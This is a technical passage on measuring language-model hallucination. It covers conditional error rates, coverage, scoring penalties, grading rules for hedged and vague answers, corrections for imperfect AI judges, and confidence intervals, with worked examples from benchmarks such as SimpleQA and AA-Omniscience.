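For GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, Jackson and colleagues report an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The model did not answer correctly on 61% of the questions, and it gave a wrong answer on 81% of those, or about 49% of all questions. Ignoring partial answers, its conditional error rate is 49 / (39 + 49), or about 56%. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. The same steps give wrong answers on about 22% of questions and a conditional error rate of about 58%. GPT-5's hallucination rate was about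 three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's, but a specific claim from either model was about equally likely to be false.

Because these results come from rounded percentages, GPT-5's conditional rate could be anywhere from 55.2% to 56.6% and Haiku's anywhere from 56.3% to 59.1%. These ranges overlap, so the published figures are too imprecise to show which rate is lower. The launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), also gives Haiku's hallucination rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another, and 28% would put its conditional rate at about 60%.

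Partial answers add more doubt. The lowest attempt rate among the 36 models was 42%, and the next lowest was 65%. Haiku gave right or wrong answers to about 38% of the questions, so it is probably the model with the 42% rate, which would mean about 4% of its responses were partial answers. If those count as not false, its conditional error rate drops to about 52%. GPT-5's could drop too, but not below 49%.

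Jackson and colleagues call Haiku more reliable than models of similar accuracy, and their figures support this, because a lower hallucination rate means a lower conditional error rate when the number of right answers is fixed. The inference fails for models of different accuracy. The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. If the model in the example learned the answers to 10 of the 20 questions it declines, its hallucination rate would rise from 73% to 84%, because the same 54 errors would be divided by a smaller number of failures. Its conditional error rate would fall from 30% to 28%.

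Current models can be compared in the same way. The table's 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as of 1 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score (right minus wrong) of 46. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. The remaining values are calculated from these figures, again without partial answers.

| Model (setting) | Test version | Accuracy | "Hallucination rate" | Overall error | Coverage | Conditional error |
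|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 88% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 38% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 90% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59% | 11% | 5% | 63% | 7% |

Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the 2025 and 2026 rows are not directly comparable. Within version 1.1, which model does better depends on the rate. Fable gave more right answers, but a specific claim from Carbon was less than a third as likely to be false as one from Fable. Rounding changes either conditional rate by less than one point.

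Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the November page, 4%. Its net score is not among the top three, so it can be no higher than 46. Because Argon made so few errors, a score in that range means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Without its exact accuracy, we can't tell whether its claims are more reliable than Carbon's. In September 2026, on the earlier version of the test, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B. A model of that size probably knows few of the answers, in which case it reached 1% by declining to answer almost every question.

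The hallucination rate also affects a well-known ranking, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Suppose Fable 5.1 began to answer correctly 1% of the questions, all of which it now declines. Accuracy would add 0.10 points to its index score, and the higher hallucination rate would subtract about 0.11, so the score would be unchanged within rounding despite the additional correct answers.

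### Single scores and the guesses they reward

A single score has to put a price on errors and abstentions, and that price determines when a guess pays. Written in counts, SimpleQA's F-score is

F = 2R / (N + R + W)

which gives 252 / 380 = 66% in the running example. If the model attempts one more question, with a probability q of being right, the denominator grows by 1 and the numerator by 2q on average. The score rises if 2q is greater than F, so guessing pays whenever q exceeds half the current F-score. For this model that means a confidence above 33%. For a model with an F-score of 20%, a guess with an 11% chance of being right is already worth making. The F-score therefore encourages the wildest guesses from the weakest models.

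A fixed penalty avoids this. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −p. A model that is right with probability q expects q − (1 − q)p from answering, which is above zero when

q > p / (1 + p)

A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. The total score is positive only if R > pW, which is the same as a conditional error rate below 1/(1 + p). In the example, with 126 right and 54 wrong, the average score is 0.36 at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 3 it is −0.18, so the model would have scored higher by declining every question.

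AA-Omniscience's net score uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth of the 36 models in the 2025 test. They suggest that a later version could reduce the penalty to 0.5, but that would lower the confidence needed to justify a guess from 50% to 33%. No single penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues note that an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than an invented load limit for a lift.

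### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose including the scoring rule in each test question, which they call an "open rubric". For example, the prompt might include the rule that a correct answer receives 1 and an incorrect one −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. A tester can run the same questions under several penalties and see whether the model changes how often it abstains. The rule can instead reward abstaining. Giving 75% credit for an abstention and none for an error creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3.

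The experiment uses four frontier models on SimpleQA to test whether the scoring rule would lead a developer to adopt a method that reduces fabrication. With this method, the model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they do not. Each table cell gives the result without the method and then with it. The conditional rates follow from the reported accuracy and net scores.

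| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Conditional error, no rule stated (calculated) | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 13% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 47% → 25% | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 49% → 29% | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 45% → 37% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method made every model's claims more reliable but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would reject it. With the stated penalty, it raised all four scores.

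The method also raised all four scores when Kalai and colleagues applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, so the penalty alone was enough to produce the gain. Stating the rule helped even without the method. Each model scored higher than under the unstated penalty, with GPT-5 going from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method. By the inequality above, more than 25% of their answers at a penalty of 3 were false, even though the prompt asked for at least 75% confidence.

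Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test with hidden scoring is closer to ordinary use. Such a test could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how serious an error would be, which a test with an open rubric does not measure.

It would be more damaging if abstention depended on whether the prompt mentions abstaining and not on the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested the proposal on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. Without the line, one model abstained at one threshold and answered at a higher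 one on 40% of the questions, which no fixed estimate of its own confidence could justify.

Larger models also respond weakly to stated penalties for wrong answers. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The confidence needed to break even by answering ranged from 9% to 99%, but the models kept answering almost every question. Wang and colleagues then discarded any answer whose stated confidence fell below the break-even level. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this improved every model's average score at penalties of 10 and above. All ten averages were still below zero, the score for declining every question.

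Other evidence shows that abstention does depend on confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models tested. The findings are compatible because a model can decline the questions it is least confident about without adjusting to the threshold in the prompt. In Kalai and colleagues' own experiment, abstention rose with the threshold in all cases but one.

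Poor compliance limits what a tester can infer from more abstention under a stated rule, but it is not in itself an argument against open rubrics, since a test should expose it. Moon found that one added line cut coverage from 80% to 9%, so conditional error rates from tests with different instructions may be based on very different sets of questions.

### Comparing models at equal coverage

A conditional error rate describes the answers a model chose to give, and most models can lower it by giving fewer. A *risk–coverage curve* shows how far. The tester ranks a model's answers from most to least confident, keeps only the top part, and plots the conditional error rate of the kept answers against coverage. With invented numbers, the model in the example might produce this curve:

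| Answers kept, of 200 questions | Coverage | Wrong | Conditional error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 90% | 54 | 30.0% |
| 140 | 70% | 30 | 21.4% |
| 110 | 55% | 20 | 18.2% |
| 60 | 30% | 6 | 10.0% |

Suppose a second model answers 110 of the same questions and gets 24 wrong, a conditional error rate of 21.8%, compared with 30% for the first model. The first model is still more accurate at equal coverage, because its 110 most confident answers contain only 20 errors. It can also answer 70 more questions if the user accepts a higher error rate.

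A tester does not need the curve when one model has both higher coverage and a lower conditional error rate. Withholding some of that model's answers at random would lower its coverage to the other model's without changing its error rate, on average, so it is at least as reliable at that coverage. The tester needs the curve when the model that answers more also has the higher conditional rate, as with Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon. To match Gemini, Fable would have to reduce its error rate from 24% to 7% by withholding its least confident answers until its coverage fell from 90% to 63%, and the published figures do not show whether it could.

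Another way to equalise coverage is to make both models answer everything. In Kalai and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini answered 37% of the questions when they were asked plainly, and 57% of its answers were wrong. o4-mini answered 97%, and 79% of its answers were wrong. When instructed never to abstain, both models answered at least 98% of the questions, and their conditional error rates were 78% and 80% respectively. Nearly all of the original 22-point gap therefore came from which questions GPT-5-mini answered. It is unknown whether o4-mini could do as well if only its most confident 37% of answers were counted.

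Researchers often reduce the whole curve to the average conditional error rate across all levels of coverage. Traub and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. With ten answers, an error ranked first counts as 1/1 when one answer is kept, 1/2 when two are kept, and so on to 1/10 when all ten are kept. It adds 0.29 to the average, while an error ranked last adds 0.01. Traub and colleagues propose averaging the overall error rate instead, in which each kept error counts as 1/10 at every level of coverage. The first-ranked error then adds 0.10 and the last-ranked one adds 0.01. The change substantially altered the rankings of 13 ways of scoring confidence on five of six data sets. For a single reader at a known coverage, the conditional rate at that coverage is still the relevant figure.

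### Figures to report together

Any report should give both coverage and the conditional error rate, because the easiest way to game either one makes the other worse. Declining more questions can lower the conditional error rate, but it also lowers coverage, and careless guessing raises both. Coverage times the conditional error rate is the overall error rate, and coverage minus the overall error rate is accuracy.

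It is better still to report the raw counts: right, wrong, declined and, where the grading allows it, partially right. Counts avoid the rounding problem in the comparison of GPT-5 with Haiku, and readers can use them to calculate whichever rate they need for a decision. A report should also give the exact instructions about abstaining and scoring, since one line can change coverage by 70 points. If the tester has a confidence figure for each answer, reporting the conditional rate at one or two shared levels of coverage makes the comparison between models fair.

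## Deciding what counts as a specific assertion and as an error

The counts of right, wrong and declined answers depend on how someone reads each response. A person or a grading program has to settle four questions, in this order:

1. Does the response give a definite answer?
2. If it hedges that answer, does it still count as an assertion?
3. Is the answer precise enough?
4. Is it true?

A tester who chooses these rules after seeing the results can move the conditional error rate by several points without changing a single response.

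### Two sets of grading rules

Under Wei and colleagues' rules for SimpleQA, a response is correct if it contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. A response is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges. On the World Cup question, "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is therefore incorrect, although it includes the right name. A response that neither contradicts the reference answer nor gives all of it is "not attempted". Read literally, this covers both "I don't know" and a true but incomplete answer.

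AA-Omniscience has a separate grade, "partially correct", for incomplete answers. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough. "Not attempted" applies only to responses that give no answer.

Incomplete answers can be misclassified when they have no grade of their own. In SimpleQA's quality check, seven of the third trainer's answers were incomplete, such as only a year when the question asked for a month and year. The automatic grader marked them as incorrect, although under the written definition an incomplete answer without a contradiction would be "not attempted".

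### Hedged errors

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 questions. The model gets 400 right and 200 plainly wrong, gives a hedged wrong answer to 50, and declines 350.

| Hedged errors count as | Wrong | Assertions | Overall error rate | Conditional error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions | 250 | 650 | 25% | 38.5% |
| Abstentions | 200 | 600 | 20% | 33.3% |

Treating hedged errors as abstentions lowers the conditional rate by 5 points. This can favour the model unfairly, because some of the 400 right answers are probably hedged too. If those still count as right, a hedged guess can only help the model. If 60 of the right answers are hedged and the tester removes all 110 hedged answers, right and wrong, the conditional rate is 200 / 540 = 37.0%.

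Researchers disagree about whether a hedged error is a fabrication. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, define a hallucination as a confident error and regard a properly hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to consider. They argue that models are poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose a model is 60% confident in each of a group of answers, and 60% are right. If every error counts as a hallucination, the model can avoid the wrong 40% only by withholding the whole group. In their simulation of a model with a 25% error rate, cutting the rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers. By hedging, a model can give answers it would otherwise withhold and still warn the reader.

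The case for SimpleQA's rule is that a hedged error still gives the user a false name, and that a rule excusing hedged errors is easy to game. A model that added "I may be mistaken" to every response would never be charged with an error. Yona and colleagues accept that hedges carry no information if a model hedges everything. They therefore require each hedge to match the model's own uncertainty, defined as how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. A grader that reads one response per question cannot check this.

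A hedged wrong name is still a specific assertion, because someone can check it and find it false. That is a good reason to include it in the main conditional rate, even if "fabrication" is too strong a word for it. Reporting how many hedged answers were right and how many were wrong lets readers calculate the rate with or without them. It also shows how well a hedge predicts an error. In the example, 45% of the hedged answers were wrong (50 of 110), compared with 37% of the others (200 of 540), so a hedge was only a weak sign of error.

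### Vague answers

A model can also avoid errors by saying less. Amelia Earhart was born on 24 July 1897, and a model that is unsure of the day can say "July 1897" or "the 1890s". Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, turn this into a method for long answers:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into short, standalone claims.
2. It states its confidence in each claim.
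3. For each claim below a confidence threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, ending with no claim at all, and states its confidence in each.
4. A selection rule keeps the most specific version that clears the threshold.
5. The model joins the selected claims into a new text.

Counting claims would not show what this costs, since a vague claim is still a claim. Goren and colleagues therefore define coverage as the share of information that the new text retains. They measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the possibilities:

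information = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that type)

The database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, so the vaguer claim carries about 70% as much information.

The experiment tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. Compared with deleting uncertain claims, the method reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve by an average of 21% on the biographies and 13% on the other questions. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2. Compared with letting the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without a graded series of versions, the average reductions were only 7% and 8%, and the method did slightly worse in one of the ten comparisons. The checker searched Wikipedia and counted a claim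 as wrong if it found no support, so some of the claims counted as errors may have been true.

Vague answers can therefore be useful to a reader, but they distort a conditional error rate unless the tester decides in advance how precise an answer must be. In the example of 1,000 questions, suppose 50 of the 350 responses that counted as declined were true but too coarse. With hedged errors included, the conditional error rate is 250 / 650 = 38.5% if the tester leaves the coarse answers out, 250 / 700 = 35.7% if the tester counts them as right, and 300 / 700 = 42.9% if the tester counts them as wrong.

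A tester can write the required precision for numerical answers into the answer key. SimpleQA gave its grader one rule for all numbers, that an answer must be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, instead gives an acceptable range for each numerical question, with a wider margin for very large quantities such as national budgets.

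### Questions that have no answer

Any specific answer to a question that nobody can answer counts as an error. A model's conditional error rate on such questions is therefore 100% if it answers any of them and undefined if it answers none, so the informative figure is how often it answers.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, gave 13 models social-media posts that showed thousands of likes and hundreds of replies, but not the text of the replies, and asked about the public reaction. The models answered in three formats: ordinary prose, a form in which every field accepted "insufficient evidence" or a blank, and a form with required fields and no way to opt out. For each of five models, the table gives the share of trials in which the model described a reaction it had no evidence for.

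| Model | Prose | Form with an opt-out | Form without an opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |

These are overall error rates. The conditional rate would be 100% in every cell above zero, which would hide the difference between GPT-5.5's 2% and its 100%. The change in format removed GPT-5.5's opportunity to abstain, so its 100% is better evidence of how it behaves with such forms than of what it would claim unprompted in conversation. Haiku's 0% also needs careful interpretation, because Haiku broke the format in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not fill in the form. That is an abstention, but a program that expected a completed form would record a failure.

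The form also determined whether a model could hedge. When Usman gave GPT-5.5 records of 20 support calls without transcripts, it picked a customer mood from a fixed list every time, but wrote that no quotation was available where the form asked for one. When the records included the transcripts, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the Claude models' refusals did not reflect a general tendency to refuse forms.

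Pooling unanswerable questions with ordinary ones changes the conditional rate by an amount that depends on how many the tester adds. Suppose two models each make 650 assertions on 1,000 ordinary questions and get 250 wrong, a rate of 38.5%. The tester then adds 200 unanswerable questions, on which any specific answer counts as an error. One model answers 20 of them and the other answers 180, so their pooled conditional rates are 270 / 670 = 40.3% and 430 / 830 = 51.8%. Reporting the two sets separately shows that the models' specific answers to ordinary questions are equally reliable and that the models differ in how often they answer unanswerable ones.

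How often a model declines unanswerable questions is also a poor guide to how it handles hard questions that have answers. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about invented artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones, and the models were more likely to abstain on the invented items. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has often seen some trace of an obscure item, which is enough to prompt a guess.

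### Splitting long answers into claims

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false. Researchers usually split it into claims and grade each one. In their main test, Fan and colleagues did this for conversations about legal cases, research and medical guidelines. Each conversation had an opening question and two follow-ups, and the model had to cite sources for its factual claims.

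A language model extracted the checkable claims, and the testers sampled up to five from each response. For each sampled claim, an automatic judge searched the web in up to five rounds and read relevant pages and PDFs in full. It then checked whether the cited source existed as described and supported the claim. A claim counted as hallucinated if either check failed.

hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / claims extracted and verifiable

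This rate has the same denominator as a conditional error rate, since both include only claims the model made. Its numerator is broader because it includes true claims that the cited source does not support.

Averaged over these three subjects and coding, the rate was 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode. With web search, the rates fell to 30.2% and 38.2%. On the research questions, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with faulty references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of its claims, down from 73.8%. On about 120 claims that two people had also labelled, the judge matched their consensus 97.0% of the time on references but only 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

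The coding results in those averages count responses rather than claims, so one invented package or function made the whole response count as hallucinated. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of being false, a response with five claims has a 41% chance of containing at least one error. A rate per response can therefore be several times the rate per claim, and an average of the two is hard to interpret.

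Even with one unit, the tester has to decide how to weight long answers. Suppose one response makes 5 claims and gets 1 wrong, while another makes 20 and gets 10 wrong. Pooling the claims gives an error rate of 11 / 25 = 44%, while averaging the two rates gives 35%. Sampling the same number of claims from each response, as Fan and colleagues did, is close to averaging. They say it also limits the advantage a model can gain by making fewer, less informative claims. Sampling fixes how many claims the judge checks, but a model that makes five safe claims will still get a lower error rate than one that makes five detailed ones.

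Claims from one answer are not independent. A model that gets a person's identity wrong will probably get the birthplace and career wrong too. Errors also carry over between answers. Fan and colleagues found that 3–20% of the wrong references in a model's first response reappeared later in the conversation. If each conversation has three responses with five claims checked in each, 100 conversations yield up to 1,500 claims. These carry less information than 1,500 claims from separate conversations, so the standard error has to account for the grouping of claims by conversation. The same applies to rewordings of one question. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked each of 60 questions in six ways and treated the question, not the wording, as the independent unit.

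### Faulty answer keys and imperfect graders

The grade can be wrong even when the rules are clear. The estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's items are faulty assumes that the automatic grader accepted no wrong answers in the quality check. Wei and colleagues found that it wrongly rejected 15 of the 1,000 answers.

A 3% fault rate hardly matters for a model that is wrong half the time, but it can dominate the result for a very accurate one. Let e be the true conditional error rate, a the share of right answers marked wrong, and d the share of wrong answers marked wrong. The measured rate is

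m = e × d + (1 − e) × a

Suppose a model's true error rate is 2%, every wrong answer is marked wrong, and faulty items cause 3% of right answers to be marked wrong too. The measured rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.9%, so more than half of the apparent errors are mistakes in the test. A model with a true rate of 4% would have a measured rate of 6.9%, which is only 1.4 times as high even though the model makes twice as many errors. This range now matters in practice. Fan and colleagues cite an accuracy of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with thinking and web search, which leaves 4.9% of answers not marked correct, and they regard the test as close to its ceiling for models that can search.

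### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If a and d are known, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

e = (m − a) / (d − a)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models. People label a sample of responses that the judge has also graded, which gives estimates of a and d. The confidence interval has to account for chance error in both the test results and this labelled sample.

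Low error rates require a large labelled sample. If the measured rate is 4.9%, the corrected rate is about 3% when a is 2%, 2% when a is 3%, and about 1% when a is 4%. To estimate an a of 3% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, people must check about 1,100 right answers.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the error rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it according to how much the judge's results on the full test differ from its results on the sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two methods and finds both reliable for estimating an average. It favours the newer forms of prediction-powered inference because their estimates vary less, especially when the judge is not much better than guessing. Handling a judge whose error rate depends on the question's difficulty remains an open problem.

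### When the grader treats two models differently

It might seem that a judge's faults cancel out when it grades both models in a comparison. Kaplan makes this argument for comparing a model before and after further training, provided the judge's biases are the same both times. The formula supports it. If a and d are the same for models A and B, then

measured difference = (d − a) × true difference

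A judge that catches 90% of both models' wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of their right ones would shrink a true gap of 5 points to 4, but it would not reverse it. If either rate differs between the models, the measured gap could reverse.

Hedging is one way this can happen. Suppose two models each give the same mix of responses as in the earlier example: 400 right, 200 wrong, 50 hedged wrong and 350 declined. One model hedges with "I think it was X" and the other with "it may have been X, but I can't confirm that". If the grader marks the first wording as incorrect and the second as not attempted, the models' conditional error rates are 38.5% and 33.3%. The grader causes the entire difference, and a larger test would only make it look more certain.

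*KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of SimpleQA, found that the grader, using the original prompt, too often marked wrong answers as "not attempted". On one model's responses, the grader agreed with human experts only 75% of the time on whether an answer was "incorrect" or "not attempted". Adding three examples of the mistake to the prompt raised agreement to 98%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) lets the grader answer "unknown" when it is unsure, and averages three gradings of each response. Averaging reduces random variation in the grades but doesn't remove a bias that all three share.

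Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that an AI judge can reverse the ranking of two models when it grades one model's answers less accurately than the other's. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B by 4.8 percentage points. Two AI judges put Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from Gemma. Applying a single Rogan–Gladen correction to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind. Prediction-powered inference with a separate labelled sample for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality separately for each model, and making weaker claims when that quality is low or differs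 between models.

A blind human check can detect unequal grading. A person grades a random sample of both models' responses by the written rules, without seeing the model names or the grader's verdicts. Comparing the person's grades with the grader's, separately for each model, shows whether the grader is harsher on one of them. In the hedging example, checking 100 "not attempted" responses from each model would reveal about 12 wrong answers from the second model and none from the first. Kaplan measures noise by comparing two runs of the same model, but that comparison would not reveal this fault because both runs would hedge in the same way.

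Human review is most useful where graders disagree. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models, used a second AI judge to regrade 3,000 responses without seeing the first judge's verdicts. One of the researchers then labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the agreements, also blind. The two judges agreed with the human about equally often, 91.4% and 90.0% of the time, but one tended to reject answers the human accepted, while the other tended to accept answers the human rejected. Switching judges raised the models' scores by 4 to 15 points, although every statistically significant difference of interest kept its direction.

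Even when two raters agree on which model is better, their scores can be wrong about the size of the difference. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a blind human rater and an AI judge scored 20 pairs of computer programs, each pair consisting of a raw and an improved version. They largely agreed on which version was better, but the gap was 2.8 times larger in the judge's scores. Nearly all the disagreement came from their scores for the raw versions. One human rater and 20 pairs are too few to show whose scores were closer to the truth.

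## Testing two rates from separate samples

Even with a perfect grader, chance alone makes a measured conditional error rate differ from the true one. The sample size that matters is the number of assertions, not the number of questions. With e for the conditional error rate and m for the number of assertions,

standard error = √( e(1 − e) / m )

Model A, the model in the running example, made 180 assertions on 200 questions and got 54 wrong, so its error rate is 30% and the standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 180), or 3.4 percentage points. Model B made 100 assertions on a separate set of 200 questions and got 25 wrong, so its rate is 25%, with a standard error of 4.3 points. Dividing by the 200 questions instead of the 100 assertions would understate model B's standard error as 3.1 points. The same mistake on SimpleQA would cut the standard error for Claude 3 Haiku from 1.2 points to 0.6,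 because Haiku attempted about 1,069 of the 4,326 questions.

### Why the formula survives a random denominator

The formula treats m as fixed, but m depends on chance. Model A might make 176 or 185 assertions on another draw of 200 questions. The *delta method*, the usual tool for a ratio with a random denominator, replaces the ratio with a straight-line approximation near its true value. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, use it for online experiments at Microsoft.

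For a conditional error rate the derivation is short. If W is the number of false assertions and e the true rate, the chance error is

W/m − e = (W − e·m) / m

The numerator is a sum over questions. A false assertion adds 1 − e to it, a right one adds −e, and an abstention adds nothing. With c for coverage, a random question produces these outcomes with probabilities ce, c(1 − e) and 1 − c. The average contribution is therefore ce(1 − e) − c(1 − e)e = 0, and its variance is

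ce(1 − e)² + c(1 − e)e² = ce(1 − e)

Over N independent questions, the variances add up to Nce(1 − e). In a large sample m is close to Nc, so the numerator has a variance of about m·e(1 − e). Dividing by m² gives e(1 − e)/m, which is the square of the standard error above.

Even in samples of this size, the randomness of m raises the variance only slightly, by about 0.06% for model A and 0.5% for model B.

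The derivation requires independent questions. If they come in groups, such as rewordings of one question or claims from one conversation, the tester should add up the contributions within each group, square each group's total, sum the squares, take the square root and divide by m. If model A's 180 assertions were 90 pairs of rewordings, with the same result within each pair, the standard error would rise from 3.4 to 4.8 points. The increase can be much larger in practice. Miller found that for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the grouped standard error was three times the ordinary one.

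### Intervals when counts are small

The usual 95% interval, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails badly at the extremes. If a model makes 10 assertions and gets them all right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The *Wilson interval* avoids this. Instead of computing the standard error from the measured rate, it asks which true rates would put the measured rate within 1.96 of their own standard errors. Solving that condition for the true rate gives

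( e + z²/2m ± z·√( e(1 − e)/m + z²/4m² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/m )

Here e is the measured rate and z is 1.96.

Two other methods use the binomial distribution, which is the exact distribution of the number of false assertions among m independent ones. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* contains every rate that an exact test would not reject. The method guarantees that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate. A *Bayesian interval* starts from a prior, here that every error rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and updates it with the counts. Given that prior and the counts, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval.

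| False / assertions | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% | 0% to 30.8% | 0.2% to 28.5% |
| 1 / 20 | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% | 1.2% to 23.8% |
| 54 / 180 | 23.3% to 36.7% | 23.8% to 37.1% | 23.4% to 37.3% | 23.8% to 37.1% |

The choice of interval matters a great deal with 10 or 20 assertions, where the usual interval can include negative error rates, but hardly matters by 180.

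Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations with known true rates. (The central limit theorem, or CLT, justifies the usual interval in large samples.) With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated level at every sample size, while Clopper–Pearson was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size above which the usual interval is safe. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals throughout, since these do no worse in large samples. This advice suits conditional rates, because a test with thousands of questions can still produce only a few dozen assertions. Clopper–Pearson is the better choice when guaranteeing at least the stated coverage matters more than a narrow interval.

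The usual interval can be inaccurate even when m is large. If a model makes 1,000 assertions and gets 3 wrong, the usual interval runs from −0.04% to 0.64% and the Wilson interval from 0.1% to 0.9%.

The *bootstrap* gives a misleading interval when the test results contain no errors. It draws many new samples, with replacement, from those results and measures how much the rate varies among them. No new sample can contain an error either, so the interval has zero width. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026), a study of extracting information from contracts, warns against reading such an interval as zero risk and also provides Wilson intervals. When the rate is conditional, a new sample may also contain no assertions, which leaves its rate undefined. The CUAD study therefore records how many of its samples were usable when a denominator became zero.

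### The difference between models A and B

For two separate samples, the variances of the two rates add up:

standard error of the difference = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

Dividing the difference by this standard error gives z, the number of standard errors between the observed difference and zero. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. The table shows the results of the test for both error rates.

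| Rate | Model A | Model B | Difference | Standard error | z | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 54 / 200 = 27% | 25 / 200 = 12.5% | 14.5 points | 3.9 points | 3.7 | 6.8 to 22.2 points |
| Conditional | 54 / 180 = 30% | 25 / 100 = 25% | 5 points | 5.5 points | 0.9 | −5.8 to 15.8 points |

The p-values are about 0.0002 for the overall rate and 0.36 for the conditional rate. Model B clearly gives false answers to a smaller share of questions than model A, but the data do not establish that its specific claims are more reliable. The data are compatible with a conditional error rate anywhere from almost 16 points lower than model A's to almost 6 points higher.

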